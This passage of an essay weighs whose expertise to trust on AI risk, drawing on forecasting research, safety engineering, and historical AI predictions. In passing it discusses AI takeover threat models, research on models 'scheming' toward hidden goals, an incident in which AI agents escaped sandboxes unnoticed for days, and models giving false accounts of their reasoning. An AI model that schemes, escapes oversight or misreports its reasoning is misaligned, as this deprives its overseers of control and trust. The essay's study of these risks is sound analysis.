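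Price's main historical example arguably favours people who build things. In January 1986, engineers at Thiokol warned NASA not to launch the space shuttle Challenger in freezing weather, because the seals in its booster rockets might fail. Managers overruled them, the seals failed and seven people died. NASA's managers had been aiming for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought the true figure was about 1 in 100. As Price acknowledges, the engineers who gave the warning had designed the system, so their expertise was much clearer than anyone's is about future AI.

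### Philosophers inside AI companies

Some philosophers now work alongside the people who build AI models. Observer's *The Philosophers Shaping Today's Most Powerful A.I. at Top Firms* (2026) describes several. Amanda Askell, who studied at New York University and Oxford, joined Anthropic in 2021 and works on how its Claude models behave. Joe Carlsmith joined in 2025 after seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Iason Gabriel, whose background is in political philosophy, leads work on AI and morality at Google DeepMind, which recently hired Henry Shevlin to work on machine consciousness and people's relationships with AI.

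Philosophers wrote most of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the values and behaviour the company wants from its models, published in January 2026. Askell, the primary author, wrote more than half of the text. Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, including those on safety and honesty, and led the revision of an earlier draft. Technical colleagues helped a good deal. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, drafted much of the material on what kind of entity Claude is, and Jared Kaplan, the former physics professor, helped set the direction. Several Claude models supplied first drafts of some passages. Outside commenters included Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor, and Paul Tighe, a Catholic bishop.

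Anthropic had to give a practical answer to the shutdown problem in Claude's constitution. It asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, even when Claude is confident that its own ethical reasoning supports doing so, because training is imperfect and a model could have bad values without anyone noticing. Anthropic acknowledges that if Claude accepts correction without agreeing with the reasons for it, Claude's actions may conflict with its values, which Anthropic was trying to avoid.

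Anthropic uses the document in training, so Askell helps determine how a leading AI system behaves, whether or not she is a typical computer scientist. Anyone who thinks only people who build AI can be experts on its safety has to decide whether her work counts as building it. Her position doesn't prove that the approach works, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document.

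Critics suspect that AI companies hire philosophers to look responsible. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports accusations of "ethics-washing" and fears that the wrong incentives will encourage a rush of poor work. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosophy professor who once taught Shevlin, told Observer that the companies are hiring people who "probe the issues", rather than "PR types". Both could be right, because a good philosopher at an AI company gets access that professors lack but also works for a business with products to sell.

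### How far the specialists disagree

People who think AI is harmless rarely make a career of preventing AI catastrophes, so a poll of safety specialists will nearly always find a lot of worry. Yampolskiy replies that AI developers are also biased, since their salaries and stock options depend on AI going ahead. He admits that he too would benefit if his field flourished, and suggests that juries of scientists from outside the field should evaluate the evidence for particular claims. That seems a better answer than pointing to the developers' bias, because opposite biases don't necessarily cancel out. Cancer specialists also choose their field, but we know that cancer exists without asking them, whereas people still disagree about whether the problem of AI catastrophe exists, and the number of worried specialists is weak evidence that it does.

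The specialists do not all worry about the same thing. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), published on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, reports interviews with 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which an AI system with the wrong goals seizes control, and two rejected it. One of the two, Alex Turner, pointed out that language models usually interpret requests as people intend them. He thought an AI might take over, but only because a human had told it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1%, and was more concerned about permanent, extreme inequality, which she put at 5%. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems unable to follow society's rules would destroy the trust that banks and courts depend on.

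They disagreed about remedies too. Six were enthusiastic about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what happens inside a neural network, but two were negative. Three wanted to slow AI development, and three thought it was a mistake to campaign for a pause. McLean looked for people with diverse opinions, which probably exaggerates the disagreement, but no one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, was available, so some of the most pessimistic views are missing. Even allowing for both, someone who believes the safety specialists still has to choose among them, just as someone who trusts prizewinning computer scientists has to choose between LeCun and Bengio.

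Eight of the 17 interviewees thought that their field was too insular. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, leaving behind academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. Much of their work appears on web forums, where it generally gets less peer review than in journals. Four interviewees also complained that too many people adopt the opinions of a few leaders such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom. This matters when counting experts, because if a hundred specialists all learned the same argument from the same book, their agreement adds little evidence beyond what the book provides.

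In the field's defence, Yampolskiy says AI safety grew up outside academia because most mainstream AI researchers were sceptical of it. The interviews also show that safety researchers tolerate criticism from colleagues, but this doesn't replace criticism from people who have never accepted the field's basic premise. Hadfield thought that many safety researchers misunderstand human values because they don't consult social scientists.

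The most common complaint, from nine of the 17, was that the field had relied too much on abstract argument. Turner cited Bostrom's claim that reinforcement learning inherently produces an AI that cares only about maximising its reward, and called it "entirely mistaken". Jamie Bernardi said that modern AI gets its capabilities from huge amounts of training data, not from reasoning from first principles as the early theorists had imagined. If such a system does seek power, it may have learned to do so from human writing, which would explain the behaviour without instrumental convergence. Evan Hubinger defended the theorists, saying they had no capable models to experiment on. Now that such models exist, he said, the best work is all empirical.

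Experiments can mislead as well. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues goals its makers don't want, with attempts to teach apes sign language in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers who had raised the animals like children reported astonishing conversations. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, and found the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, see similar faults in the work on scheming, including a reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions and vague theories. They say they want better methods because they take the danger seriously.

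*Instrumental Choices*, which appeared ten months later, has several of the controls they asked for, so the field seems able to learn from criticism. But all these experiments concern current models. A practitioner who is sure that people will keep control of much more capable systems has no more evidence from those systems than a philosopher who is sure that people won't.

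## The case for forecasters

AI practitioners and safety specialists make predictions about systems that don't exist yet, but they don't earn those roles by predicting accurately. Some people think predicting AI is a separate skill that neither building models nor studying their dangers teaches.

In *AI Timelines* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, would arrive. He put the chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He also argued that no obvious job or credential makes someone an expert on the question. Comparing AI models with brains requires neuroscience as well as AI. Judging whether AI could make the economy grow explosively requires growth economics and economic history. Estimating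 how long an invention will take, when little is known except how long people have been trying, is a problem in probability.

Karnofsky thought AI researchers had some of the relevant knowledge, but that relying on them alone would be like asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers-advice organisation, adds that someone can publish AI papers as a specialist in one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the whole field. Karnofsky's comparison works well for the distant future but less well for the next year or so, when a lot depends on models that AI companies have already built and nobody else has seen.

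Karnofsky expected sceptics to tell him to come back when hundreds or thousands of experts had reached a consensus, as they have on climate change. He agreed that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular, but gave three reasons not to wait. First, a consensus might come too late. If greenhouse gas emissions had only just started rising and climate science didn't exist, it would be a bad idea to spend decades building the field before cutting them. Second, taking the idea seriously might be the quickest way to find its flaws, since experts with devastating objections may not bother to answer something they find silly. Third, people who ignore every claim that lacks a consensus can never be among the first to act on an important one. The third reason is weaker than it looks, because ignoring such claims also protects people from many false alarms. Karnofsky partly allowed for this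 by asking readers to look hard for flaws before they act.

In 2022 a group of volunteers reviewed his article as an exercise in finding faults. They thought his figures followed reasonably from the reports he cited, but complained that he hadn't explained how much weight he gave each one. The weights matter because the reports' estimates differed. One report, which compared the cost of training AI with the size of the human brain, implied about an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100, while another, which used only basic facts about past effort, implied 20%. Six of the nine pieces he cited came from Open Philanthropy itself, as he disclosed. The volunteers also wanted a more concrete definition of transformative AI, and warned that forecasts of an early arrival might make developers rush and spend less on safety.

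A bigger gap in the argument is that nobody could check Karnofsky's own forecasts for many years. He gave good reasons to think forecasting is a distinct skill, but he didn't give a way to tell who has it.

### How superforecasters earn the name

The psychologist Philip Tetlock had been working on that problem for decades. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) recounts that in the 1980s Tetlock noticed highly respected analysts disagreeing fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, which made it unclear what the word "expert" meant.

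Tetlock collected forecasts from various kinds of experts between 1987 and 2003 and compared them with what happened. According to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019), many did worse than chance, and all did worse than simple statistical rules. The worst were "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything. The "foxes", who combined many sources and doubted their own ability to predict, did better.

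From 2011 to 2015, the research arm of the US intelligence community ran a forecasting tournament for five university teams. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. The project required a bachelor's degree, but its thousands of volunteers included a retired pipe installer and a former ballroom dancer, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012.

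*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, when the volunteers answered 199 questions that stayed open for 102 days on average. After the first year, the five most accurate people from each of 12 experimental groups became the first superforecasters. The researchers put these 60 people, about 2% of the total, into five elite teams.

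In the second year, the 60 superforecasters beat every other group by a wide margin. If they had merely been lucky, their accuracy should have fallen back towards the average. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 predictions per question as news came in, against 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. The result is harder to interpret because the researchers put them in elite teams, which improved their working conditions, while testing whether their skill would last. According to a figure Kokotajlo cites from Tetlock's book, roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, far more than luck would produce.

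Tetlock has also said that the Good Judgment Project was 25–30% more accurate than a prediction market of professional intelligence analysts, who had access to classified information. This suggests that outsiders who use public information well can beat insiders with secret information, which would weaken the case for trusting AI company employees because they see the models first. But the project combined its volunteers' forecasts with an algorithm that gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the result closer to 0 or 100%. Some of the accuracy came from the algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show that individual volunteers were better than individual analysts.

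### Brier scores and calibration

The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. In its simplest form, the score for N forecasts is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

where f is the probability someone gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes are expensive. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The tournament also added the squared gap for the event not happening, which doubles these numbers and gives a scale from 0 to 2.

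People can expect their best score by saying what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect to score 0.21 by saying so, but 0.30, which is worse, by claiming to be certain it will happen.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely will occur. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A good forecaster also needs what statisticians call resolution, the ability to tell the rainy days from the dry ones. Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters did better on both measures, and that resolution explained much of their advantage. In the middle two weeks of the time a question was open, superforecasters averaged 0.19 on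 the tournament's scale, where lower is better. Ordinary teams with training in probability scored 0.28, and untrained people working alone scored 0.39.

One forecast is very little evidence of a forecaster's skill. In September 2011, a forecasting tournament asked whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill at least one civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such deaths occurred in a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which counted as a yes. Trained teams scored a very poor 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained individuals, but they were more accurate over the whole tournament. By the same reasoning, an AI expert who made one famous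 prediction that came true has hardly any track record.

### Short horizons and unfamiliar subjects

Most of the tournament's questions were about politics and economics in the next few months. The people who answered them well may not know much about AI, and 80,000 Hours also doubts that skill at predicting current events carries over to radically new events decades away. Tetlock says there is no evidence that geopolitical or economic forecasters can predict anything ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". In his earlier research, experts' accuracy declined towards chance when they predicted about five years ahead.

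Superforecasters also begin with what Tetlock calls the outside view. They ask how often similar things have happened before, then adjust for the details of the case. This works well when people agree on what counts as similar. A forecaster who compares advanced AI with earlier inventions, such as electricity, will start with a very low chance of human extinction, while one who compares it with the arrival of a more capable species will start with a much higher chance. Yudkowsky calls the resulting argument "reference class tennis", and there is no record of past cases that would settle it.

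Defenders of superforecasters usually argue that they don't need to be specialists, because they can read what specialists say and combine it. The Good Judgment Project taught its volunteers to average the estimates when they found several from polls, models or experts (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*). Tetlock sees a use even for hedgehogs, because they build detailed theories that foxes can then compare. People who did well on one kind of question also tended to do well on others, whatever the region, which suggests that they had a general skill rather than inside knowledge of, say, Italian politics.

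I find nothing in this reply that makes subject knowledge unnecessary.

Mellers and colleagues report that the better forecasters in the tournament knew more about politics than the rest, so one would expect the better forecasters on AI questions to know more about AI. In Collins and Evans's view, reading a field's literature is a poor substitute for talking to the people in it. Averaging also works best when each expert has a different piece of the evidence. If experts disagree because the decisive evidence doesn't exist yet, combining their opinions can't supply it.

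Forecasters who have studied AI closely give different answers from those who haven't. In 2022, 33 superforecasters thought there was a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by about 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a group of especially successful forecasters who had looked at AI much more closely, put the chance at about 28% by 2030, using the same definition. It is hard to say how much of the gap comes from knowledge, because ChatGPT appeared between the two forecasts and people who already think AI is important are more likely to study it. Specialists also had no clear advantage over superforecasters in the tournament those 33 took part in. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, found the two groups about equally accurate on the 38 questions it examined.

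### When AI models forecast as well as people

Superforecasters may be losing their special position for another reason. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, including Tetlock, 2025) introduced a continuing test that compares AI forecasts with human ones. Epoch AI points out that a model can't have seen the answers in its training data, because the questions concern events that haven't happened yet. Half of the questions are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The other half are "market" questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and often call for judgment about one-off events.

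In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no model had done before. The institute warned that its human forecasts dated from 2024, and said the results were more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

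Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, replied eight days later with *Not So Fast*, which objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline dates from July 2024. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are central to their method. The company considers the questions too narrow, since one of the market questions asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, while its clients ask about new and poorly documented risks. It also suspects some models of copying market prices. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown.

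An independent analysis, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, gives some support to that suspicion, but the humans didn't do well in it either. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were less accurate on market questions than the prices the forecasters could see. None was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and only 57 of their market questions had been resolved, so the benchmark can't show a small difference between them and the best AI. The comparison is also arguably unfair to AI. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* noted that it compares a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member.

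Newer contests address the complaint about the old baseline. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly pits ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points per question. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that by the summer of 2026 their lead was 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, although, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best and the contest covered only four months. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026)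 says the models are now close.

These results don't show that AI systems are experts on AI risk, because the questions have the same short horizons that limit what superforecasters can prove. But AI researchers and philosophers can now use these systems to get competent short-run forecasts without having the skill themselves. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

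Legislators often need to know how much a particular law would change the risk, which is harder to forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts its author spoke to thought AI was improving at these questions but still trailed the top superforecasters.

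## The case for drawing on several disciplines

Superforecasters make up for what they don't know by reading specialists and combining their estimates. Other people would prefer specialists to work together, because they think the hardest questions about AI need evidence and skills that no single profession has.

Nathan Ballantyne, who introduced the term "hybridised question", provides the philosophical basis for this view. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) defines an expert as someone with enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Experts trespass when they judge questions in a field where they lack either. Linus Pauling, for example, won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace, then insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. He accused medical researchers of fraud when they found otherwise, and vitamin manufacturers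 paid for his campaign.

Pauling had obviously left chemistry, but people may not notice that they are trespassing when a question is hybridised, meaning that it takes evidence or skills from several fields to answer. Palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study what killed the dinosaurs, and any of them could reach an answer without realising that they lacked evidence from the other fields. Ballantyne thinks that learning a question is hybridised gives people a reason to be less confident.

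This advice applies to both sides of the dispute over AI. When Hawking, a physicist, warned that AI could redesign itself ever faster, he was making a claim partly about machine learning. A machine learning researcher who predicts mass unemployment is likewise making a claim about economics, and one who expects AI to replace doctors needs to know what doctors' work involves.

### Excuses for trespassing

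Experts who trespass on another field sometimes say that it has nothing relevant to offer. Ballantyne accepts this as a reason to ignore astrologers, but warns that people are quick to dismiss fields they don't know. Others say that evidence from their own field settles the question, but if it did, it would be surprising that informed people still disagree.

Psychologists have found that intellectual skills transfer most reliably between similar tasks. This weakens the most tempting excuse for claiming expertise outside one's own field, which is that such skills carry over. In one classic experiment, boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than others when researchers changed the depth of the underwater target they were shooting at. But people also apply skills where they don't belong. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked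 how old the captain was, about three-quarters gave a number. Someone new to a field usually has no track record there that would expose this kind of mistake.

When a question extends into another field, Ballantyne suggests that experts learn that field, answer only the part that belongs to their own, or make conditional claims of the form "if economists are right about this, then that follows". They can also ask a colleague from the other field to test their answer, which is why he proposes that people "never trespass alone".

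Some of his critics think he is too suspicious, because neighbouring fields overlap. A security engineer who has spent years protecting banks could recognise a badly built sandbox at an AI company without having trained a model. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, agree that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise, but think they also need to know whom to defer to and how cautiously to disagree, which people mostly learn through long experience in a field.

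In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on his blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith asks who decides the boundaries between fields. He points out that communities of experts mostly certify one another, so a group can occupy a subject without having the knowledge it claims. He calls this "epistemic squatting". Chemists can show their knowledge by doing useful things with chemicals, but nobody can yet demonstrate an understanding of superintelligent AI in this way. Who counts as a trespasser also depends on the definition of an expert. Bostrom is a trespasser by Galanos's definition, while Yampolskiy would say the same of AI researchers who have never worked on safety.

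Smith also thinks Ballantyne neglects what outsiders can contribute. He cites a study that asked roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to get people to wear uncomfortable safety gear. Each group came up with more novel ideas for the other groups' fields than for its own. But novel ideas can be bad, so the study is a better reason to ask outsiders for suggestions than to trust their conclusions. Ballantyne could accept that, since he objects to holding confident opinions about other fields, not to investigating them.

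### Hinton and the radiologists

At a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* that he compared them to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. According to the economist Joshua Gans, who was there, nobody objected, including Yoshua Bengio, who was also on stage.

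Ten years later, the United States had about 10% more radiologists and a severe shortage of them. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. A young doctor wrote in The New Republic that they knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions, so the forecast may have slightly worsened the shortage.

In a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton said that one of two reasons his prediction failed was that demand for health care is elastic, meaning people use much more of it when it gets cheaper or faster. AI helps radiologists read scans more quickly, so hospitals do more scans. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is now also short of 600 imaging technicians.

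His other reason was that he hadn't known enough about the job. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student, a doctor with a physics PhD who didn't particularly like people and did nothing but interpret scans.

People outside computer science already had evidence on both points in 2016. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. The growth in demand also had a precedent. When a Vancouver hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists became 27% more productive with X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans within a year, but none of them lost their jobs. In the US, imaging use per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

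A rough calculation shows how these two facts could explain why radiologists kept their jobs. Suppose AI halves the time they spend reading each scan and changes nothing else. Reading took 36% of their day, so a hospital doing the same number of scans needs 18% fewer hours of their work. If the number of scans then rises by 22%, and the other work rises with it, the hospital needs as many radiologists as before. American radiology caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, although an ageing population and wider insurance coverage probably contributed.

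Hinton's two reasons leave out the law. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Regulators also demand much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor. Malpractice insurers are reluctant to cover such software because one faulty program can harm many patients.

Gans thinks Hinton's expertise covered predicting that AI would read scans, but not advising people to stop training radiologists. The distinction is useful, but even the technical prediction was premature. AI models had beaten radiologists on benchmark tests, but most could look for only one condition in one type of image, and their accuracy could fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a different hospital. Hinton admits he was "way early", though he still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually. Mitchell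 Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, believes AI could already replace many radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*.

Gans also admits that he found Hinton's argument compelling at the time. He and his co-authors became more doubtful when they researched radiologists' work for a book and identified five tasks that would still need people. Despite his training in economics, he didn't see the problem until he looked at the job. Hinton could have avoided most of the trouble by claiming only that hospitals would need fewer radiologists if reading scans were the whole job and the number of scans stayed the same. Any radiologist could then have told him that the first condition was false.

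### Predicting abilities and predicting effects

Hinton had made two forecasts at once, one about what AI would be able to do and one about what hospitals would do about it. In November 2026 the commentator Richard Hanania drew the same distinction for AI in general. People in the industry often say that the public should believe them because they have been right so far. Hanania agrees that those who predicted very fast progress were clearly right, but says the prediction that AI will transform the world is a separate claim. He finds it more puzzling, given their success, that AI has not yet brought rapid growth or widespread job losses.

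Radiology shows how law, insurance and the variety of tasks in a job can slow the effects of a new ability, but this explanation doesn't cover every occupation. Machines already make 94% of decisions about removing content on Facebook, according to Mousa. Hinton expects AI to replace call centre workers because cheaper answers won't make people complain much more. Most workers don't have laws that require a licensed human to do their work, which weakens Gans's argument that the survival of radiologists, who looked so vulnerable, should make everyone more confident about other jobs.

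Hanania's distinction gives more reason to doubt insiders' forecasts of unemployment than their forecasts of losing control of AI. Mass unemployment would require thousands of employers to adopt AI, but a model could escape from one company's computers even if no one else had adopted it. The consequences of an escape would also depend partly on how governments and other companies responded.

### Safety engineering

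Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the discipline of system safety, studies how accidents happen in systems that rely on software. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies her work to AI. The central idea is that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators, managers and rules, and that no component is safe by itself.

Reliability is different from safety. An accurate facial recognition program can be dangerous if someone uses it to persecute a minority, but pilots can safely use AI weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong, because they receive live measurements and have trained for sudden changes. A company that teaches its model to give fewer harmful answers has made it more reliable, but whether the model is safe depends on who uses it and how.

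This approach also changes the dispute between LeCun, who blamed the sandboxes for the Hugging Face break-in, and Bengio, who worries about the agents' autonomy. A safety engineer could agree with both, because the model, the sandbox and the monitoring staff were all supposed to keep the agents under control. It would be just as important to ask why, by Kokotajlo's account, nobody noticed for days.

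Safety engineers also bring methods from other industries. One is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Companies in the nuclear, defence and automotive sectors have used safety cases for six decades, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). Heidy Khlaaf proposes defining an "operational design domain" for AI systems, meaning the conditions in which a system is supposed to work properly. She argues that without one, there are too many possible uses for anyone to assess the risks.

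Both methods work best when people can say in advance what a system is for, which is hard with a model that companies sell for almost any purpose. Dobbe calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron and suggests simpler systems for many safety-critical uses. That may be good advice for a hospital, but it doesn't help an AI company control a general-purpose model it has already built. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), which also takes a safety engineering approach, warns that current methods lack the theories needed for adequate assurance about how AI systems will behave. If a model can give a false account of its own reasoning, engineers also need AI practitioners to tell them which evidence to trust.

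### Social science, law and economics

In the 2019 paper *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, argued that developers who train AI on human judgments need to know when people judge well and when they don't. They proposed experiments in which people would play the part of the AI, so that researchers could test methods of supervision before models were good enough to play that part themselves.

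Psychologists can help judge whether keeping a human in charge is an effective safeguard. Mousa describes a 2004 trial in which specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while another group who read the same images without prompts found 68%. Many in the first group seemed to relax when the computer flagged nothing.

Seven years after Irving and Askell's paper, AI safety researchers still do less of this work than they would like. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Researchers in every discipline compared valued studies of people more than they practised them. They blamed lack of time most, followed by lack of money. One interviewee had planned an experiment that would have cost $300,000, while another estimated that a purely computational paper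 costs less than $1,000.

Technical researchers favoured human studies less than their sociotechnical colleagues did, and collaborated least with other disciplines. Bo and colleagues attribute this partly to bias and unfamiliarity, but some of the doubts are reasonable. A governance specialist complained that existing trials of how people interact with AI are badly designed. Respondents also thought human studies were less useful for future dangers than for current ones, which makes sense because researchers can't study people who have lived through an AI takeover. The sample came mainly from one conference, so it may not represent the field.

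Lawyers and economists study who pays when something goes wrong, which affects how careful a company will be. The maker of IDx-DR, a program that screens for eye disease without a doctor, promises to compensate clinics for damages from the program's mistakes if they followed the instructions. This gives the company a reason to limit where clinics use it. The same approach would do less to prevent an existential catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage and there might be no one left to compensate.

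### Whether wide panels dilute technical judgment

AI practitioners could object that on a panel full of lawyers and economists, the opinions of the few members who understand the models will be outweighed. Official panels do mix disciplines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, lists the economist Daron Acemoglu as a senior adviser alongside Hinton. The objection is right about any panel that simply averages its members' opinions. Suppose two members have tested a safeguard and think it has a 60% chance of failing, while eight who have never seen it guess 10%. The panel's average is 20%, which mostly reflects the guesses.

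A panel can avoid this by asking the two testers about the safeguard and the economists about adoption, which follows Ballantyne's advice to answer only the part of a question that falls within one's own field. But the parts affect one another. A company racing its competitors may skip tests, so the chance that a safeguard fails also depends on economics and law. Dobbe criticises the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI because separate working groups handled technical and non-technical matters, and nobody properly addressed how the two interact. Panel members therefore need to question one another's assumptions, which takes longer than writing separate chapters.

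Technical people may also dominate a mixed group. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees said that "the safety groups have money and presence" at the conference where most of the respondents were recruited. Bo and colleagues also warn against "human-washing", in which researchers include human subjects in a study only to make it look more valid. A panel could similarly invite a social scientist and then ignore what they say.

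Even a sincere attempt to consult another field can fail, because outsiders can't easily tell whether the person they ask is typical of that field. Hinton, for example, knew a radiologist, but one who never talked to patients. Ballantyne acknowledges this problem but doesn't solve it.

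## How well AI researchers and their critics have predicted AI

Hinton's forecast about radiologists failed partly because he was predicting what hospitals would do. People who build AI ought to be better at predicting what computers will be able to do, and they have made such predictions since the 1950s.

### Simon and Dreyfus

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The same paper made three other ten-year predictions, including that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Both men later won the Turing Award, so they knew the technology. But as AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell* recounts, the strongest chess programs of 1968 still played well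 below master level, and no computer took the title until Deep Blue in 1997.

Their best-known critic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, that early successes had misled the field. Researchers believed that intelligent activities differ only in complexity, so they expected the methods that worked on easy problems to work on hard ones. Dreyfus thought people also rely on abilities that digital computers lack, such as tolerating ambiguity and telling the essential from the incidental. He divided intelligent activity into four types and said that programmers could handle only two. Progress on the others, he said, would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", and the only existing prototype was the human brain.

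AI researchers reacted badly to this. Seymour Papert of MIT began a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, in which he accused Dreyfus of reviving an "old game" of inventing curious arguments about AI. In a chapter headed "Liars?", Papert examined whether Simon had hidden unexpected difficulties.

For decades Dreyfus looked like the better forecaster, and in 2007 he said he figured he had won. Judged by Simon's timetable, he was right. But today's AI systems run on digital computers, cope with ambiguous language and prove important new theorems. Dreyfus's defenders can fairly say that developers succeeded only after they stopped writing rules for intelligent behaviour, the approach he attacked, and built neural networks that learn from huge numbers of examples. However, he was wrong that progress would take a different sort of computer.

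Simon was therefore right about what was possible but badly wrong about when, and Dreyfus was roughly the reverse. Dreyfus also had the easier side of the argument, because someone who predicts every year that AI will disappoint will be right in most years without knowing anything about it, but will miss the year when it doesn't. He deserves more credit than such a person because he gave reasons, some of which help explain why the early programs stalled.

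### The spreadsheet error

One famous dispute is weak evidence, but Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala did a more systematic study in 2012. They analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. This suggested that working on AI did not help people predict when it would succeed.

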